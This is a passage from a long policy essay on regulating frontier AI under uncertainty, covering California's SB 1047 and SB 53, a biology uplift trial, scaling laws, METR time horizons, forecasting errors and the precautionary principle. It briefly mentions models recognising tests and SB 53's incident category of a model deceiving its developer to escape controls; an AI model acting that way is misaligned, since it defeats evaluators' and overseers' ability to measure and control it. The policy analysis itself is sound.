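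The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policy, and they too want more transparency and an early warning system. Casper and colleagues still object that Bommasani's group proposes four milestones that are too vague to guide anyone. The first, for instance, is a classification of AI risks, which arguably already existed. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the statement's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not list.

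The most useful of the four milestones is a "blueprint" that maps possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a capability will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that this closely resembles an if-then commitment, and argues that those who call for evidence-based rules should name the evidence that would trigger them. This is a good test of sincerity, because someone who always asks for more evidence but cannot say how much would be enough in practice opposes all regulation. A blueprint also needs a standard of proof, because people will disagree about whether a model has the specified capability.

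After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, delivered in June. Bommasani was a lead writer of both documents, but the California report takes a broader view of evidence, counting predictions from theory, simulations and historical comparisons alongside observed harm. It recommends taking precautions early, while they are still easy to build in. Its main example is the internet. Engineers designed the first networks for a small community of people who trusted each other, and by the time millions of strangers had joined, the security flaws were too deeply embedded to remove. The report takes no position on any bill, but recommends a "trust but verify" policy, under which companies publish what they know and outsiders check it.

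### Theory and analogy

Evidence about a future harm is stronger when it requires less inference. Theory and analogy require the most, followed by tests of a model on its own, trials in which people use the model, and near misses in the real world. Stronger evidence tends to arrive later, so a government that insists on it will have less time to respond.

Theory can sometimes be enough to predict harm. Bommasani and colleagues note in the California report that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. Researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. These predictions worked because scientists understood the relevant physics. No comparable theory lets anyone calculate what an AI model of a given size will be able to do, or how much it will help a criminal.

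Analogies are even weaker evidence, because whoever makes the argument can choose them. The California report relies on tobacco and oil, two industries that concealed what they knew, though it cautions that AI companies may have different motives. It also gives shorter accounts of pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where regulation worked well. A good analogy can identify something worth checking, such as whether companies have unpublished research. Neither theory nor analogy does much to establish when a danger will arrive.

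### Capability evaluations

Developers can test a model before releasing it and repeat the test on its successors, so evaluations can show how a capability is changing as well as its current level. By mid-2025 the trend was worrying. According to the California report, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their field. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert level set below the company's threshold for serious help with cyberattacks. These results come close to the trajectory analysis that Newsom found missing from SB 1047, though most came from the companies themselves.

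A high score shows that a model can do the task in the test. It does not show whether a person could use that ability to cause harm, and exam-style tests are a poor guide to that. A low score is harder to interpret, because the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do, or the model may have recognised the test. The California report describes current methods as immature and notes that there is no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to human abilities.

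### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial measures that addition directly by giving some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial of laboratory biology up to that time. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had spent no more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. From June to August 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

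The researchers randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The tasks imitated reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, but with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Volunteers received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

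The main measure was how many volunteers completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but chance could explain these differences. Volunteers with AI also tended to get further before they failed. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

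These figures make it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but the models may still have made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people completed the core tasks. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

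The models available to the volunteers included o3, which had beaten nearly all the experts on the written tests, yet they did little to help beginners at the bench. When volunteers asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice such a mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training may get more out of the same models, since they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the models would not help a hostile biology graduate.

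The study also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The volunteers did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks did not form a single continuous project. On the other hand, the volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside the sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design.

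The most serious limit is the age of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer ones while the trial was running, and the volunteers received them only for the final weeks or days. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had already replaced the models in the study with newer ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is still valuable as a baseline. If researchers ran it again with newer models and the gap between the groups widened, they would have good evidence that the danger was growing. The trial also gives a rough idea of the risk from open-weight models that are about as capable as the leading models of mid-2025.

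### Near misses

A near miss is an event that reveals a danger without causing its full damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program intended to count the computers on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of the machines online within a day. According to the California report, it could have operated for months without detection if it had been better coded. Researchers had been warning about weak security since at least the 1970s, and the program proved them right on a working network with real users and defences.

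Such proof does not guarantee a response. The authorities prosecuted Morris and left the underlying weaknesses in place. People may even take a near miss as reassurance. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier shuttle flights, but because the shuttles landed safely, managers concluded that some damage was acceptable. The failure of those seals later destroyed Challenger. A government cannot learn from a near miss if the company that witnessed it does not report it, which is why the definition of a reportable incident matters so much in AI law.

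### SB 1047 and its hypothetical harms

SB 1047 would have required developers to report near misses, among other things. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said the bill targeted AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model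 that posed such a risk.

The bill thus combined process rules with a substantive ban, and its critics focused on the lack of evidence for the harms. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. Wiener told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI should make it easier. He showed that the motive exists but assumed that AI would make a difference, which was the point in dispute. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill explicitly because of the next generation of AI, which no one could yet test.

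Lofgren's stronger objection was that the bill relied on tests and standards that did not exist. Without a standard evaluation, a developer could not say with confidence whether its model might cause a critical harm, yet could be liable for getting the answer wrong. This was a defect in the ban, but less of a problem for the duty to test, since evaluations will take longer to mature if nobody has to run them.

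Newsom did not dismiss the danger as hypothetical. Besides objecting to the missing trajectory analysis, he said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored how people would use a model and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. This last complaint suits ordinary products better than ghost risks, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to summarise emails.

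### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The legislature cited the California report among its reasons. The new law uses the same 10^26 threshold for model size as the old bill, so Newsom evidently objected less to such thresholds once the duties were lighter.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
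|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
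| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also prohibits materially false statements about the risks and protects whistleblowers. Perhaps its most useful provision for a ghost risk concerns models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous capability while it is still confined to one company.

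New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The bill described in the California report, when legislators were still considering it, included yearly third-party audits. The final law is closer to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

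### Whether disclosure has produced evidence

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy behind SB 53 as starting with transparency and building the evidence base for future regulation. The law has been in force since January 2026, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the strategy is working. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, so officials may have learned a good deal that the public cannot see. The National Law Review listed the attorney general's anonymised yearly reports on whistleblowers' disclosures among the steps still to come.

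The documents that developers publish don't clearly show that the law is working either. The main companies were already releasing test results before the law existed, including the alarming ones of 2025, and the law accepts the same kind of document as compliance. The law may have made it harder for companies to stop publishing these results, which would be useful even if they disclosed nothing new. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose, so two companies can test for the same danger in ways that nobody can compare.

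The state also does not routinely check what it receives. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is an advocacy group's criticism, but it fits the text of the law, which relies on trust and provides little of the verification that the California report's formula also calls for.

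SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is a more basic weakness. The law lists four kinds, and three of them require that death, injury or other harm has already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, these definitions would not require the developer to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Adding such events to SB 53 would place little burden on developers and would give the state the kind of evidence it most needs before a first disaster.

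## How well jumps in capability can be forecast

Incident reports and test results describe existing models. To act on a ghost risk in time, a legislator also needs some idea of what the next models will be able to do. Forecasters often treat three separate questions as one: whether the average performance of AI models follows a trend, whether a particular ability appears gradually or suddenly, and whether a small gain in ability makes a large difference in practice. A forecaster can be right about the trend and still fail to predict when the one ability that matters will appear. Officials can also watch an ability improve for years without noticing that it is about to become useful to criminals.

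### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its average error, called the loss, is lower when it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If there is enough data and the model is large enough, the loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, whether the model is small or large.

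Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise in 2022 with a fuller formula for the loss, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text, and *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. They found that developers had been building models too large for the text they used. The correction changed how companies spent their money, but the loss still followed a smooth curve. In 2023 OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

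Forecasts of a model's loss are among the most reliable in AI, but they are of little use to a legislator because nobody can tell from the loss alone which abilities a model will have. The original scaling laws also cover only training on text, whereas much recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

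In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, such as three-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than guessing while larger ones did well. They called such abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If a dangerous ability arrived in the same way, tests of one generation of models would give no warning that the next would have it.

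Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 30% to 60% to 90%, its score goes from 1% to 13% to 66%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, most of the jumps they examined became gradual improvements. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

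This explains the curves well, and it helps forecasters because a finer score can reveal progress that an all-or-nothing score hides. It is less reassuring about danger, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. Someone who needs the right sum, for example, needs all four digits to be correct.

Later work also found that some of the jumps remain under a different scoring method. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tasks models perform no better than guessing until their loss falls below a particular value, even under a continuous measure. In the same year Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that researchers can sometimes predict such a jump by giving small models extra training on the task in question. Their method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the small ones. If developers increase training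 computation several-fold each year, the method gives at most a year's warning, and only to people who already know which task to test.

### Smooth progress and sudden danger

A project with many steps can go from hopeless to feasible when each step becomes only slightly more likely to succeed. If a task requires 20 independent steps to succeed, each with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^20.

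| Success on each step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An increase in the success rate per step from 90% to 99% looks modest on a single-step test, but it raises the success rate on a 20-step task from about 12% to about 82%. An official who saw only the single-step scores would have little reason for alarm.

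The table simplifies real tasks. A model may notice and fix a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than the table suggests, but errors can also cause further errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous AI, cites experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate on later steps in models that do not reason before answering. A model that did reason first stayed relatively stable after 100 turns.

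How much an attacker loses by failing also matters. At a 12% success rate, someone who can try 20 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Many hacking attempts are easy to repeat and failures often go unnoticed, so a model can become dangerous for hacking while it is still unreliable. A failed attempt to grow a virus may waste weeks of work and scarce materials, so a would-be attacker needs a much more reliable assistant.

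AI agents tend to become reliable at a task some time after they first succeed at it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates from data on software tasks that AI agents will succeed 80% of the time at what they can now do half the time in about 14 months. The delay would be shorter on the faster trend of recent years. For dangers that require reliability, it gives officials some time between the first successes and a practical threat.

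### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to put practical ability on a single scale is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and each model by the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, called its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and the model usually finishes a task several times faster.

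METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Since these people are new to the task, a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. METR then runs the model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

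log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. The chance is one half when log₂ *t* = α/β, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The horizon averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeds on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

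The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using some old estimates |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
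| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*Confidence intervals in brackets, where METR gives them.*

The 131-day figure, a little over four months, is the most useful of these because it has an interval and reflects recent progress. But the change from 165 to 131 days came mainly from the new set of tasks, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones.

Estimates for individual models are much less certain. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It put the horizon of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is equivalent to about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The estimates are uncertain because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more,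 and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested possibility that could affect the doubling time too.

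Equal steps on METR's graph may also represent unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult each task is for AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern. A model might stall at some task length, or advance quickly through a whole range of lengths once it can do the shortest tasks in that range.

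METR published a new round of tests in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when the researchers asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

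Sources disagree about how far the horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those observed on internal work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and typical internal tasks at only a factor of two or three. The methods differ, since Naam relies on extrapolated horizons and Redwood's comparison uses a 50% success rate. By either estimate, a horizon overstates the length of job that a company can safely hand over to AI.

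### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the dangers of language models. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that models had acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems.

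Most of the experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the top virologists when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the virology comparison. The experts' forecasts for this ability were therefore at least five years too late. Most of the experts had doctorates and worked in the relevant fields, so ignorance of biology does not explain the mistake.

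Forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on a difficult written biology test, but they overestimated how much models would help beginners with lab work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial with 153 novices. The group included 30 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. The models helped less than most of them expected. The median forecaster also thought that 12% of the volunteers without AI would complete the core tasks, but only 7% did.

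AI specialists have also underestimated the pace of progress. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Predictions that set the date too early have a longer history. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent errors of this kind are smaller. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August of that year. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Six months later METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the predicted date was about half a year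 too early. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that forecasters as a whole overshot in their predictions for 2025.

In 2026, by contrast, the forecasts that missed were mostly too low. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. The Redwood Research analysis found a larger miss on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Horizons on those tasks were around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, but its author had expected them to be about four times as long.

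### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses human ability. It made many checkable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By then the group had lengthened its forecast. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes a revision that moved autonomous AI research to the early 2030s and superintelligence to around 2034. Kokotajlo pointed out that 2027 had only been a central estimate.

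The dates soon moved earlier. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The revision was based partly on METR's newer results, which suggested a shorter doubling time, and partly on judgment. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether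 any finite horizon does.

The largest revision followed METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their central forecast has moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and back within 19 months.

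The evidence for the last revision is weaker than the size of the revision suggests. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central claim. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes several other people who reconsidered their forecasts because of the same report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

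### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on numbers like these at all for catastrophic risks. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. The second is to calculate from theory, as an astronomer does when using physics to predict an asteroid's path. The third is forecasters' own judgment, which is all they can offer when there are no similar cases and no adequate theory. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for anyone else to trust that judgment.

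A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and for rare events the number needed becomes impractical. Suppose one forecaster gives a type of disaster a 1% chance in each case and another gives it 0.1%. The chance of seeing no disaster in 100 independent cases would be 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. A hundred cases without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence for the second forecaster, and human extinction can't provide even that many cases. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, but no track record could show which group was nearer the truth.

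A government that refuses to use a probability still acts on one. If it declines to buy a cheap safeguard against an enormous loss, it is treating the loss as very unlikely, and it would do better to state the figure and let others criticise it. Officials therefore have to make a judgment, but this does not make an expert's figure more accurate, and a precise number can give a guess more authority than it deserves.

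A better reply is to break the forecast into parts, some of which people can check. The biological risk study asked experts separately when models would acquire certain abilities and how much those abilities would raise the danger. One of the abilities appeared within a few years at most, much sooner than the experts had predicted. Nobody can test the risk estimates this way, because an epidemic with a yearly probability of 0.3% would happen about once in 330 years, and one with a probability of 1.5% about once in 67.

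The objection is therefore strong against estimates of catastrophe and weaker against forecasts of capability, where Cotra could see within two months that something was wrong. Even those forecasts provide less of a track record than one would expect from their number, because most of them depend on the same underlying pace of progress. When AI speeds up, nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction. A forecaster who did well in 2026 may have good judgment, or may just have been optimistic about AI in a fast year.

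### Dates, ranges and rankings

The range of dates forecast from METR's data can span more than two years. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every 131 days, the horizon reaches 167 hours in June 2027. The date moves to June 2026 if Opus 4.6 was really at the top of its interval and the doubling time is 89 days, and to October 2028 if it was at the bottom and the doubling time is 196 days.

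These extremes are unlikely to occur together, but the range covers only one source of doubt, because it assumes that the trend continues and that the tasks resemble METR's. On the easily checked software tasks that Redwood Research studied, a horizon 20 times as long as 12 hours would already exceed a month of work. On work that needs judgment, models may be much further from a month-long horizon. This calculation would be a weak basis for a law that takes effect on a fixed date in 2027, but a government could use it to decide whether to prepare within the next two or three years.

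For a specific dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, even a range of dates is hard to defend. There is no long series of measurements to extrapolate, and as the 20-step example shows, a project can quickly become feasible once its weakest steps improve. Forecasters can more reasonably rank the dangers to watch. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the result, and misuse comes sooner where an attacker loses little by failing and can try again. On both counts, the exploitation of software flaws ranks ahead of laboratory biology, and AI that could find and exploit such flaws did arrive in 2026. The same reasoning supports testing models more often on whole tasks and on the steps where they still fail than on other single steps.

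## Precaution, expected cost and keeping options open

Two governments with the same forecast can reasonably choose different policies, because they may follow different rules for deciding under uncertainty. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of arriving and would cost society $100 billion if nobody acted. A government could ignore the danger. It could impose strict rules now, which would prevent all the harm but cost $15 billion in lost benefits. Or it could spend $2 billion on preparations and wait for a warning. If the danger then came with enough warning, the government would impose the rules at a cost of $15 billion, but $10 billion of harm would still occur because it started late.

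### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to put off action against serious harm. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations summit on the environment. Under this principle, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

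This weak version rules out one excuse for inaction and leaves the government to judge which measures are worth their cost. In the example, either strict rules or preparation would satisfy it. Newsom could have endorsed it in his SB 1047 veto message, since he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists took this position in the Wingspread Statement, which they drew up in Wisconsin in 1998. For AI, it could mean a licensing system that lets companies develop only systems they have already proved safe. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay in favour of building up governments' capacity to regulate, argues that every revolutionary technology creates some risk, so a strict burden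 of proof would prohibit the most transformative kinds of AI for the foreseeable future.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version, notably in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against creating any unproven risk also forbids the precautions. If a regulator keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain, some patients die whom the drug would have saved. Sunstein argues that the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power, which heavy regulation arguably kept expensive. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented.

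Sunstein's objection defeats the strong version as a general rule, but a government can still put the burden of proof on developers in a particular field. Drug companies must show that their products are safe and effective, which works fairly well because clinical trials can test both to an agreed standard. AI developers have no equivalent trial, so a similar burden could amount to a ban.

The European Union's version of the precautionary principle is close to an ordinary comparison of costs, because it requires regulators to weigh the cost of acting against the cost of not acting. According to Winter and Bullock, this version underlies the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models.

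### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, ignoring the danger could cost 100. Preparing could cost 102, because if the warning never came, the government would have spent 2 and still suffered the full harm of 100. Strict rules cost 15 whatever happens, so they are the maximin choice.

The maximin rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case, would favour precautions even if the danger had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving, because it ignores probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. But ignoring probabilities is an advantage under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes.

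The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe choice guarantees, and could face intolerable outcomes from the other choices. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, used these conditions to define a narrow precautionary principle, and added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Sunstein also accepts a narrow version, under which regulators who cannot assign probabilities to a catastrophe should take special care to prevent it, while considering what the precautions cost and whether they create serious dangers themselves.

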